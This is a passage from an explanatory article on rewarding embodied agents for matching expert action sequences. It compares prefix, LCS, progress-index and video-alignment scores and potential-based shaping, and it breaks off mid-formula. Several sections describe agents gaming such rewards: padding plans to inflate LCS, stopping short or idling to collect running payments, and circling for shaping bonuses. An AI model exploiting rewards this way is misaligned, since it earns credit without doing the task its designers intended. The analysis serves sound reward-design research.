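# Rewarding agents for following an expert's action sequence, and why they may not finish the task

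## Sparse rewards and expert demonstrations in embodied tasks

In an embodied task, an agent acts in a physical place or a simulation of one, for example by finding a mug, washing it and putting it on a shelf. The agent may be a robot, a program that steers a simulated robot, or a language model that types commands into a text description of a house. These tasks take many actions, and researchers mostly use a sparse reward, which is 1 if the agent completes the whole task and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent almost never completes the whole task, so designers often add a second reward for reproducing an expert's demonstrated actions in order. Agents trained this way can become good at the opening of the demonstration and still fail to finish the task.

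### Three household benchmarks

Much of the work on this problem uses a family of simulated homes that began with *ALFRED* (2019), a benchmark by Shridhar, Han and colleagues. An ALFRED agent gets an English instruction, such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker", and sees one of 120 simulated rooms through its own camera. At each step it picks one of 13 actions: five that move it or turn its view, seven that handle objects, and one that ends the attempt. To handle an object, it must also mark the object's pixels in the image. It succeeds if every object is in the required place and condition when the attempt ends. *AgentSpec* (2026) still uses seven tasks from the benchmark, including putting a heated apple in the fridge.

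ALFWorld, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues described in *ALFWorld* (2020), turns the same homes into text games. The agent reads a goal and a list of the furniture in the room, then types commands. After each command, the game describes in a sentence what the agent now sees, or replies "Nothing happens" if the command cannot work. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten commands, including go to, open, take, heat and put. They are coarse, so a single "go to" replaces all the small turns and steps that ALFRED requires. The agent wins when it reaches the goal, and it usually has a limit of 50 commands.

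*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models that take both images and text. Its household part, EB-ALFRED, has 300 tasks. The model receives the instruction, the current camera image, the list of permitted actions (171 to 298, depending on the objects in the room) and a record of what it has tried and whether it worked. It answers with a plan of one or more actions, such as "find an apple". The reward is 1 if the room ends up as the instruction requires and 0 otherwise. An attempt stops after 30 actions, after more than ten invalid ones, or when the model returns an empty plan because it wrongly treats the task as finished. A model that makes this mistake once tends to repeat it.

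ALFRED also supplies 8,055 demonstrations, averaging 50 small steps each, all generated by a planning program. The planner had the location of every object, so each demonstration goes straight to each object it needs, without the searching required of an agent that has only what its camera has shown. In one of ALFWorld's sample games, the player looks for a cloth in a drawer, finds a candle, shuts the drawer and tries the countertop. A bonus for copying a planner's route would not reward the player for opening that drawer.

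### The heated apple

Take the task of putting a heated apple on the table. An expert completes it in ten actions:

1. go to fridge
2. open fridge
3. take apple
4. close fridge
5. go to microwave
6. open microwave
7. heat apple
8. close microwave
9. go to table
10. put apple on table

This ordered list is the expert sequence, and its length, k, is 10 here. A rollout is one attempt at the task by the agent in training, or one plan sampled from it. Heating counts as a single action, and the agent still holds the apple afterwards. An agent that never closes the fridge or the microwave still puts a hot apple on the table, so the expert sequence is only one of several ways to do the task.

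### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The state is everything true of the environment at a given moment, including where the apple is and whether the microwave is open. An embodied agent usually sees only part of the state. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár et al., 2018), the work behind ALFWorld's game engine, notes that in text games the reply to a command describes only the agent's surroundings, so the agent has to act on the history of what it has seen and done. An action is one move, such as "open fridge". The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. For a language model, it is the probability of each possible next action given the history, written $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$.

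The return is the reward that the agent collects from a given step onward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, an agent that puts the hot apple on the table with its tenth action has a return of 0.91 at the start. If it wanders and needs fifteen actions, the return is 0.87. Discounting is thus a mild pressure to be quick, and with γ = 1 the pressure disappears.

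Suppose the agent never gets a hot apple onto the table. Every reward and return is then 0, whether the agent reached the microwave with the apple in hand or spent the whole attempt opening and closing a drawer. Training makes better attempts more likely, but here no attempt counts as better than another. A first success is also unlikely. If the agent chooses each of the ten required actions correctly with probability 0.7, it completes the task in $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, of attempts, about one in 35. At 0.5 per action, it succeeds in about one in a thousand.

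That arithmetic is harsher than the benchmarks because it treats any wrong action as fatal. A limit of 30 or 50 steps leaves room to recover from many mistakes, but not all (an ALFRED agent that slices the only apple cannot then deliver a whole one). Even so, results in practice have been discouraging. Shridhar and colleagues first tried to train their ALFWorld agent by rewarding it for reaching the goal. It had to compose commands word by word, and they estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at about 7 in $10^{44}$. The agent made no meaningful progress, so they trained it to imitate a rule-based expert instead. An agent built on a pre-trained language model can write sensible commands, but it still tends to complete few tasks. In *On-Policy Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Offline Reward for Multi-Step Embodied Planning*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) started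 from an open model with seven billion parameters that completed 2% of EB-ALFRED tasks before training.

Sparse rewards also don't distinguish useful actions from useless ones within a successful episode. Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025), in *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, give the example of an ALFWorld agent that puts a book on a sofa in six actions, including an attempt to close a side table, which does nothing. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, that useless action has a return of 1, the same as picking up the book.

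### Policy gradients and GRPO

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of the policy in the direction that raises the expected reward. In the simplest version the agent produces a rollout with total reward R, and training raises the log-probability of every action in it in proportion to R:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

If R is 0 for every rollout, the right-hand side is 0 and the policy does not change. Even when there is some reward, the estimate varies a great deal between samples. Murphy describes a common remedy, which is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the agent could expect anyway. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

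Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gets its baseline from the rollouts themselves. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, and Wu and colleagues apply it to household planning. For one prompt the model samples a group of G rollouts, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

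and in the basic method every action in rollout i receives that same $A_i$. A further term penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

If one rollout in a group of eight completes the apple task under a sparse reward, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of +2.6 and each failure gets −0.4. If none of the eight succeeds, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing. (Implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) With a 2.8% chance of success per rollout, this happens to about four groups in five. A group in which all eight succeed also contributes nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore discard a group if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its rollouts earn a perfect reward.

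When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it removes the scale of the rewards. If a reward gives partial credit, and four rollouts in a group score 0.02 while the other four score 0.06, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for four failures and four completions. When a group contains only partial attempts, GRPO therefore reinforces the slightly better ones as strongly as it would reinforce a finished task.

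### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does without rewards and trains the model to reproduce the expert's outputs. In the form that Kruengkrai and Yoshino use, the loss on one demonstration is the average negative log-probability of the expert's actions $a^*_t$:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid h^*_t)$$

Each term uses the expert's own history $h^*_t$, so the model gets as much training on "put apple on table" as on "go to fridge", even if its own rollouts have never got past the fridge step. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, because an agent can collect reward only for actions it reaches. But relying on the expert's history is also SFT's weakness. At test time the history is the agent's own, and after one mistake the agent may be in a situation that no demonstration covers. A reward for the actions doesn't constrain the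 reasoning before them, whereas SFT, as Wu and colleagues point out, trains the model to reproduce every word of the output, including any reasoning. They think this makes overfitting more likely.

Kruengkrai and Yoshino show that if the reward is sparse, the discount factor γ is 1 and the agent learns only from its successful rollouts, then the reinforcement-learning objective is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) objective, applied to the agent's own successes instead of the expert's. GRPO also lowers the probability of rollouts that scored below their group's average.

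### Full completion and partial measures

Full completion means satisfying every goal condition of the task, and the success rate is the share of attempts that achieve it. Benchmarks often report a softer number beside it, the share of goal conditions that hold when the attempt ends. For the task of putting a hot potato on the countertop, Shridhar and colleagues count three conditions in ALFWorld: the agent has heated something, a potato is on the countertop, and a heated potato is on the countertop. The apple task has the same three. A third quantity is how far the rollout follows the expert sequence before the first difference. These numbers can disagree badly:

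| Rollout | Opening actions shared with the expert | Goal conditions met | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the expert for six actions, then stops | 6 | 0 of 3 | no |
| Follows the expert for seven actions, then stops | 7 | 1 of 3 | no |
| Takes the apple, closes the fridge, puts the cold apple on the table | 4 | 1 of 3 | no |
| Leaves the fridge open, otherwise does everything | 3 | 3 of 3 | yes |
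| Follows the expert to the end | 10 | 3 of 3 | yes |

The rollout in the fourth row matches the expert for only three actions but completes the task, while the one in the second row matches for seven and ends with the agent at the microwave and the task unfinished.

Partial measures are useful, especially when success rates are close to zero, but an agent can score on them without understanding the task. Shridhar and colleagues tested an ALFRED agent without giving it any instructions. In familiar rooms, it met 5.9% of goal conditions by doing the usual things to familiar objects, but completed none of the tasks. Partial measures can also rank agents differently from task completion. In the EB-ALFRED results of Yang and colleagues, Gemini-1.5-Pro achieved more of the subgoals than Claude-3.5-Sonnet (67.4% against 65.3%) but completed fewer of the tasks (62.3% against 64.0%), although the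 gaps are small and both models are now old.

A bonus for matching the expert's action sequence turns a partial measure of success into a reward, so an agent can earn reward long before it can reliably finish the task. An agent that gets each action right with probability 0.7 completes the apple task in 2.8% of rollouts, but it gets the first four actions right in 24% of them. If every further match adds a little more reward, the agent should learn to continue past the microwave and on to the table. It may still learn the start of the sequence and not the end, either because the reward makes a partial plan worth keeping, or because the agent stops improving too early even though the reward is sound and finishing the task earns the most.

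## How an agent's actions are scored against the demonstration

A match score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how well a rollout agrees with the expert sequence. Some scoring rules compare lists of actions, others the states that the actions produce, and others video frames. A perfect copy of the expert gets the best score under every rule. Scores for imperfect rollouts differ between rules, sometimes greatly, and almost all of an agent's rollouts are imperfect early in training.

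### Position by position, and by prefix

The simplest rule checks the rollout against the expert sequence one position at a time. If $a_i$ is the rollout's action number i and $a^*_i$ is the expert's, position accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a^*_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two actions are the same, and 0 if they differ or the rollout has already ended. The rule needs only action labels, meaning the names of the actions. It forgives a wrong action in the right place, which costs 1/k, but it doesn't forgive bad timing. If the agent starts the apple task with one useless action and then copies the expert perfectly, every later action sits one place too late and the score is 0.

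Prefix matching counts only the matched prefix, the unbroken run of n agreeing actions from the start. The linear version of the score is n/k. Wu and colleagues tried this version but prefer a quadratic one:

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{k(k+1)}$$

This is 1 + 2 + … + n divided by 1 + 2 + … + k, so action number i adds i times as much as the first. In the apple task, the first correct action adds 0.018 and the tenth adds 0.18, and an agent that gets halfway earns only 0.27. Both versions need action labels, and both ignore everything after the first disagreement, even if the agent goes on to finish the task.

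The k in these formulas can be smaller than the number of actions in the whole demonstration, because Wu and colleagues cut each demonstration into one training prompt per step. Each prompt contains the expert's actions up to that step and the camera image from that moment, and the model writes a plan for the rest of the task. They score this plan against the expert's remaining actions only. A prompt that starts just before "go to table" has k = 2, and getting that one action right earns 0.33.

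### Longest common subsequence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *RoboGPT-R1* that a prefix score gives no credit for recovering from a mistake. If an agent goes wrong early, then corrects itself and finishes the task, its score stays where it was at the first error. They instead train their household planner, a three-billion-parameter model, with a reward based on the longest common subsequence (LCS). The LCS is the longest list of actions that occurs in the same order in both the agent's and the expert's sequences, with gaps allowed.

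A short program finds its length. Let L(i, j) be the LCS length for the first i actions of the rollout and the first j actions of the expert sequence. Then

$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i = 0 \text{ or } j = 0 \\ L(i-1,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{if } a_i = a^*_j \\ \max\big(L(i-1,\,j),\; L(i,\,j-1)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program fills in a table of these values, and the last cell, L(m, k) for a rollout of m actions, is the LCS length. Suppose an agent copies the expert but never closes the fridge. After three actions, L(3, 3) is 3. The expert's "close fridge" has no match, so L(3, 4) is still 3. The next action, "go to microwave", matches, so L(4, 5) is 4, and the count rises to L(9, 10) = 9. Liu and colleagues divide the LCS length by k, which gives 0.9 here. The score requires action labels and depends on their order, but it ignores which actions fall between the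 matches.

### Three rollouts of the apple task

Rollout A performs the expert's first nine actions and stops, so the agent ends at the table still holding the hot apple. Rollout B performs every action except "close fridge". Rollout C performs all ten actions in reverse order. Its first action fails because the agent has no apple to put down, and only the three "go to" actions succeed.

| Rollout | Full completion | Position accuracy | Linear prefix | Quadratic prefix | LCS / k |
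|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: first nine actions | no | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| B: fridge left open | yes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| C: reverse order | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

None of the four rules ranks B, the only successful rollout, above A, which fails. Position accuracy and both prefix scores rank A far higher, and LCS gives them the same score. If a training method compares A with B and reinforces whichever has the higher prefix score, it will teach the agent to stop at the table.

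The quadratic score widens the gap because it gives most of its weight to late actions, and B's matched prefix ends early. Wu and colleagues calculate how much this score can differ from the sparse reward. For failures, the largest possible difference is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 0.82 for k = 10, the same as A's score. For successes, it is 1 minus the score of the successful rollout that departs from the expert earliest. If that rollout is B, the difference is 0.89. It reaches its maximum of 1 if an agent goes to the table first, then fetches the apple and does the rest correctly, because that agent has no matched prefix.

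These rules all give C a low score, but a rule that ignores order would not. For example, the share of the expert's actions that appear anywhere in the rollout is 1.0 for C.

### VirtualHome and the first LCS rewards

*VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) used LCS as a reward for household plans well before language models wrote such plans. Crowd workers described everyday activities, then translated the descriptions into programs using blocks adapted from a tool that teaches children to code. A program for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit, watch. The resulting dataset has 2,821 programs, with an average of 11.6 steps. A simple grammar generated another 5,193 programs, which paid annotators described in words.

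Their model, a recurrent neural network, read a description (or watched a video) and wrote the whole program. It learned first by supervised training and then by a policy-gradient method with the reward

$$r(w, g) = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(w, g)}{\max(|w|, |g|)} + 0.1\, r_{\mathrm{sim}}(w)$$

Here w is the generated program, g is the expert's program, |w| and |g| are their lengths, and $r_{\mathrm{sim}}$ is 1 if the simulator can execute w and 0 otherwise. The first term divides by the length of the longer program, whereas Liu and colleagues always divide by the length of the expert's program. The second term is included because a program can resemble the expert's and still be impossible to run.

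Training on LCS raised the LCS match modestly. On the generated programs, the average match rose from 0.729 after supervised training to 0.767 with the LCS term alone and 0.774 with both terms. These figures average the LCS ratios for actions, objects and complete steps. The share of programs that the simulator could execute fell from 38.6% to 35.5% with LCS alone, but was 39.8% with both terms. On the human-written programs, most of which the simulator could not run because it supported too few actions, the match rose from 0.410 to 0.447. Puig and colleagues had no automatic test of whether a program achieved its purpose. They showed people animations of 40 programs with match scores between 0.5 and 1. The ratings mostly agreed with the scores, but some programs with near-perfect scores got poor ratings, perhaps in some cases because the animation was imperfect.

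The most useful figures for judging match scores come from comparing different people's programs for the same activity. Puig and colleagues found an average LCS ratio of 0.40 for watching television, 0.26 for making coffee, 0.08 for folding laundry and 0.04 for cleaning. The low figure for cleaning is unsurprising, since "clean" could mean almost anything. Making coffee is more specific, but one person's program would still typically get only about a quarter of the full score against another's. Some demonstrations were also incomplete. Workers who checked 100 of them judged 64% complete, 28% missing minor steps and 8% missing crucial ones, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. An agent that perfectly matched a demonstration missing a crucial step would reproduce a program that doesn't work.

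### Padding

The choice between the two ways of dividing the LCS length matters most when a rollout contains extra actions. Adding actions to a rollout doesn't change k, and it never shortens the LCS, because every common subsequence is still there. LCS/k therefore never falls as actions are added, and it often rises.

If the agent in rollout C performs the reversed sequence twice, the LCS can include "go to fridge" from the first pass and "open fridge" from the second, and the score doubles to 0.2. After ten passes, or 100 actions, the LCS contains the complete expert sequence and LCS/k is 1. EB-ALFRED would stop such an attempt by its 30th action, and the apple would not be on the table. The VirtualHome ratio stays at 0.1 because the rollout's length grows in proportion to the LCS.

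Dividing by the longer sequence also has a drawback, because it penalizes useful extra actions as well as useless ones. If an agent opens five drawers to find something and then follows the expert's ten steps, it scores 10/15, or 0.67. Under prefix scoring, one action near the start that isn't in the demonstration ruins the score, but actions after the kth have no effect.

Ghosh and Srivastava (2021), in *Mapping Language to Programs using Multiple Reward Components with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of padding from VirtualHome. A program for watching television contains all the expert's commands in order, mixed with irrelevant and repeated ones, and they note that it still has the best possible LCS. This is true of the LCS length and of LCS/k, but the VirtualHome ratio would be lower. Ghosh and Srivastava added two penalties to discourage padding. The first counts commands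 whose object is unrelated to the task description, and the second counts commands that form a pair with the preceding command that also occurs elsewhere in the program. Each count is divided by the program's length.

Their method also learned a weight for each part of the reward by comparing expert programs with generated ones. LCS received the largest weight, 0.50, and the repetition penalty received 0.14. The irrelevance penalty received a small negative weight, so irrelevant objects slightly raised the reward, probably because experts also use objects that the description leaves out, such as a remote control. When Ghosh and Srivastava dropped LCS and kept only measures that don't use the expert program, the model wrote worse programs and sometimes empty ones, which are always executable.

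More recent systems do little to limit plan length. Liu and colleagues warn that under simple string matching, a model can increase its reward just by generating more actions, since some are bound to overlap with the reference plan. Yet their own score is LCS/k, and nothing in their reward depends on the length of the plan. A separate format reward checks that each action is well formed and exists, so unnecessary actions pass as long as they are valid. The only hard limit they report is 3,072 tokens per response, which probably leaves room for about a hundred actions. Wu and colleagues ask the model in the prompt for no more than 20 actions and cap the response at 4,096 tokens, but their reward has no length term either.

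Padding may be more of a theoretical danger than a real one in these two cases. Both models start from supervised training on plans of sensible length, and Liu and colleagues also add a small penalty for drifting from that starting point. Their trained model completed more than half of the EB-ALFRED tasks, which a model that padded heavily could not do within 30 actions. However, the score itself does not prevent padding, so the protection depends on the starting point and the test conditions.

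### Issuing an action and achieving its effect

All the rules so far compare the names of actions, but an agent can issue the right action without achieving anything. Wu and colleagues show their trained model doing this in EB-Habitat, a second household simulator in EmbodiedBench. Told to move a ball to the sofa, the model went to the TV stand and issued "pick up the ball", which the simulator rejected because the ball was out of reach. It repeated both actions with the same result. Then it went to a table, where "pick up the ball" worked, carried the ball to the sofa and put it down.

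An expert who knew where the ball was would need four actions: go to the table, pick up the ball, go to the sofa, and put it there. The model's eight actions have a matched prefix of 0 and an LCS/k of 1 against that sequence. LCS looks like the better rule here because the model completed the task, but LCS/k also rose to 0.25 after only two actions, with credit for a pick-up action even though the robot did not have the ball.

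Prefix matching is safer in this respect. If the agent starts in the same state as the expert and the simulator has no randomness, the same actions have the same effects, so a matched prefix is real progress through the demonstration. This is guaranteed only until the first action that differs, but LCS keeps counting matches after that point. An agent that skips only "take apple" in the apple task goes on to "heat" and "put down" an apple that is still in the fridge. LCS/k falls by 0.1 for any missing action, whether or not the task depends on it, so this agent scores 0.9, the same as rollout B, which delivered the apple. Its linear prefix score is 0.2.

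An action can also match the expert's by name but undo progress on the task. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that failed to put two rolls of toilet paper on the back of a toilet. It placed the first roll, then repeatedly found and picked up toilet paper, apparently the roll it had already placed. An expert also picks up toilet paper twice, so the names match, but picking up the same roll again undoes half the work. Equally good actions can also have different names. EB-ALFRED numbers objects of the same type, and if the task calls for any book, "pick up the Book_2" is as good as "pick up the Book" but doesn't match it.

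A designer has to run a plan to score its effects. Wu and colleagues avoid this during training because comparing two lists takes far less computation than running a simulator. VirtualHome's executability term is a partial solution. It detects a program that tries to pick up something out of reach, but it gives a full score to one that runs without errors and leaves the job half done. Ghosh and Srivastava acknowledge that none of their own metrics, which include executability, measures task completion.

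### Counting stages reached

A progress index goes further and compares states. The designer lists K stages in order, $g_1, \dots, g_K$, and a counter p starts at 0. At each step t the agent is in state $s_t$, and the counter moves on if that state is close enough to the next stage:

$$p_t = \begin{cases} p_{t-1} + 1 & \text{if } d(s_t,\, g_{p_{t-1}+1}) < \epsilon \\ p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

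Here d is a distance measure and ε is a threshold. The match score is $p_t / K$. With exact symbolic states, the distance test becomes a yes-or-no check, such as whether the apple is hot.

Suppose the stages of the apple task are holding the apple, holding a hot apple, and having a hot apple on the table. Rollout A scores 2/3, B scores 1 and C scores 0. This is the first rule that ranks B highest, and it does so because the designer left the fridge door out of the list. If the stages were all ten states of the demonstration in full detail, B would be stuck at stage three because it never closes the fridge, and the index would behave like a prefix score. The quality of the index therefore depends on someone knowing which parts of the demonstration matter, and writing down three stages for one task is much easier than writing down stages for thousands.

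The index doesn't measure how the agent reached each stage or what it did in between. In the form above, it also never goes down, so an agent that heats the apple and then loses it still scores 2/3. Computing the index requires access to the state of the environment, which is easy to get in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

### Aligning video frames

If the designer has only a video of the expert, its frames have to stand in for states. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with a simulated robot arm and humanoid. The rewards use no action labels from the demonstration. A pre-trained image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and $d(o_t, \tilde{o}_j)$ is the distance between the lists for the agent's frame $t$ and the demonstration's frame $j$. The agent's video has $T$ frames and the demonstration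 has $\tilde{T}$. One baseline is a progress index that treats each demonstration frame as a stage and moves to the next when this distance falls below a threshold.

Optimal transport treats the two videos as piles of frames and looks for the cheapest way to turn one into the other. Each agent frame has a weight of $1/T$ to give away, and each demonstration frame must receive $1/\tilde{T}$. Let $q_{t,j}$ be the weight sent from frame t to frame j. Moving it costs $q_{t,j}$ times the distance between the two frames, and the best plan q is the one with the smallest value of

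$$\text{total cost of all moves} - \epsilon H(q)$$

where H is an entropy term that spreads the weight a little and ε here sets its strength. The agent's reward at step t is minus the cost of the weight that frame t sends out under the best plan. Nothing in the formula refers to order. If the agent's video were the expert's played backwards, it would get the same total reward as a perfect copy. Wu and colleagues also tried optimal transport on numerical representations of action descriptions, and it did worse than their prefix score. They suspect that such measures find similarities that mean nothing.

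Dynamic time warping, which engineers developed in the 1970s to compare recordings of speech, takes the order of the frames into account. It minimises the same sum of distances, but the two videos' first frames must match, as must their last, and the matches in between can never go backwards. Any number of the agent's frames can match a single frame of the demonstration. This accommodates a slow agent, but it also lets an agent wait at an intermediate stage for most of the attempt with little penalty.

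TemporalOT, a variant of optimal transport, counts only distances between agent and expert frames whose positions in their sequences differ by no more than a fixed number of steps. This keeps the order roughly right and discourages waiting, provided the agent and the expert move at the same pace. If the demonstration contains a long pause or a rushed section, the score also rewards the agent for copying that timing.

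Huey and colleagues propose ordered coverage, which they call ORCA. It turns each distance into something like a probability that the agent is currently at stage j of the demonstration, $P_{t,j} = \exp(-\lambda\, d(o_t, \tilde{o}_j))$, where λ sets how quickly the value drops with distance. The coverage $C_{t,j}$ measures how well the agent has passed through stages 1 to j in order by time t:

$$C_{t,j} = \max\big(C_{t-1,j},\;\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\big)$$

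The agent has covered stage j by time t if it had already covered j earlier, or if it has covered every stage before j and is at j now. The reward at time t is $C_{t,\tilde{T}-1}\,P_{t,\tilde{T}}$, which is high only while the agent is in the final state and has covered all earlier stages. This reward depends only on the rollout up to time t, whereas optimal transport and dynamic time warping can't score any part of a rollout until it is finished.

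The recurrence resembles the one for LCS, except that coverage multiplies the values of P instead of adding 1 for each match. Suppose the demonstration consists of three frames: the apple in the agent's hand, the agent at the microwave, and the apple on the table. An agent that comes close to each in turn, with P = 0.9 every time, ends with a reward of 0.73. If it skips the microwave and never gets above P = 0.2 for that frame, it ends with 0.16, whereas LCS/k would give it 0.67. Multiplication thus penalizes skipping heavily, and in the tests that Huey and colleagues ran on videos with altered speed, ORCA did far better on average than the other three alignment methods. But a frame the agent can't reproduce also lowers the coverage of every frame after it. This might reduce Rollout B's reward, depending on whether the picture shows the open fridge.

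All four methods depend on which details the image network captures. Huey and colleagues found that their agents that failed on slowed-down demonstrations had learned the general motion but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. The researchers think the distance measure responds more to the large, moving arm than to small things near it. The apple task has a worse problem because a hot apple looks just like a cold one. An agent that carries the apple to the microwave, stands there without heating it and then puts it on the table could produce almost the same video as the expert.

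## How a match score becomes a reward

After choosing a match score, a designer still has to decide when the agent receives it, how large it is relative to the reward for finishing, and whether the agent keeps it if the rollout fails. Depending on these choices, an agent that stops one action short of the end can keep a reward of 0.9 or nothing for the same matched actions.

The examples here use the apple task, with a reward of 1 for full completion and 0.1 for each action in the matched prefix. The discount factor γ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

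### Bonuses, running payments and final scores

The simplest scheme gives the agent a one-off bonus of 0.1 each time its matched prefix grows by one action. If the agent performs the expert's first nine actions and stops, it keeps 0.9. If it finishes, it gets ten bonuses plus the completion reward of 1.0, for a total of 2.0. An agent that leaves the fridge open but still delivers a hot apple gets only three bonuses, for a total of 1.3.

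A running reward instead gives the agent its current score at every time step. After nine matched actions the agent gets 0.9, and it gets another 0.9 for each further step it stands at the table. With a limit of 30 actions, it collects 23.4 by waiting. An agent that finishes in ten actions ends the episode with 6.5. The ordered-coverage reward of Huey and colleagues is also a running reward, but it is high only in the demonstration's final state, so an agent that waits halfway gets little.

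The third option is to score the whole rollout once, at the end, as Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues do with their household planners. If γ is 1, this gives the same total as one-off bonuses, but later. A bonus comes right after the action that earned it, which helps a learning algorithm that uses the reward from each step. GRPO evaluates whole rollouts, so the delay does no harm. Wu and colleagues don't run the simulator during training, so their match score also has to substitute for the completion reward.

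### Potential-based shaping

A one-off bonus is safe from repetition only if someone keeps a record of what the agent has already earned. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a general repair, which is to charge the agent for losing ground as much as it earns for gaining it. Each state s gets a fixed score Φ(s), its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

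$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding up this bonus over a rollout of N steps, with the usual discounting, gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last remain. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. If the last potential is 0, shaping lowers the return of every rollout from that start by Φ(s₀), so it doesn't change which policy is best.

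The argument also works action by action. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on a, the ranking of actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues note that this holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of bonus carries this guarantee.

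In the apple task, let Φ be 0.1 times the length of the matched prefix, and 0 once the episode is over. The first nine expert actions earn 0.1 each. If the agent then stops, Φ falls from 0.9 to 0, and this deduction cancels its earlier rewards. If it puts the apple on the table instead, the same deduction applies, but it also receives the completion reward of 1, so the tenth action earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the total is 1. With γ = 0.99, the finishing agent's return is 0.91, the same as without shaping, and stopping still earns 0.

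| Rollout | One-off bonuses | Running payment | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after nine actions | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Waits at the table until the 30-action limit | 0.9 | 23.4 | 0 |
| Leaves the fridge open, completes the task | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Follows the expert to the end | 2.0 | 6.5 | 1 |

Of the three methods, only potential-based shaping gives the two successful rollouts the same total reward. The agent that leaves the fridge open receives less reward along the way, but it loses less at the end.

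### Endings and time limits

The guarantee depends on the last potential being 0, which designers can easily miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, entering the first gives a shaped reward of 1000γ, and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ. If γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the ending with a reward of 0.

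An earlier proposal gave no shaping bonus on the final move. Grześ shows that this only moves the problem back one state. In the apple task, an agent that stopped after nine actions would avoid the final deduction and keep its 0.9.

A time limit also counts as an ending. If a simulator cuts the agent off after 30 actions, the state at that moment needs zero potential in that rollout, but it keeps its normal potential in rollouts that pass through it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) makes the same point about training episodes of fixed length. In EB-ALFRED, the rule would also have to cover attempts that end because of too many invalid actions. If the designer forgets to set the potential to zero at the cut-off and gives 0.2 per matched action instead of 0.1, an agent that waits at the table until the cut-off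 keeps 1.8, while one that finishes the task gets 1.

The agent may also be unable to predict the deduction at a time limit. A policy that receives its whole history can count its steps and anticipate the cut-off, but one that receives only the current image can't, so it will sometimes lose 0.9 in a situation where it usually loses nothing.

### Keeping the progress index in the state

Φ has to be a function of the state, but a match score usually can't be determined from the room alone. Suppose two agents are standing at the microwave, each holding the apple, with every door closed. One has performed the expert's first five actions, so its matched prefix is 5. The other opened and closed a drawer first, so its matched prefix is 0. The rooms are identical, but the potentials are 0.5 and 0. If both agents go on to finish, the first will collect another 0.5 and the second another 1. A learner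 that predicts future reward from the room alone will settle on some average of the two, which is wrong for both.

The remedy is to make the progress index part of the state. Ng and colleagues did this in a grid world where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. They enlarged the state to record the flags collected so far, and used the potential

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

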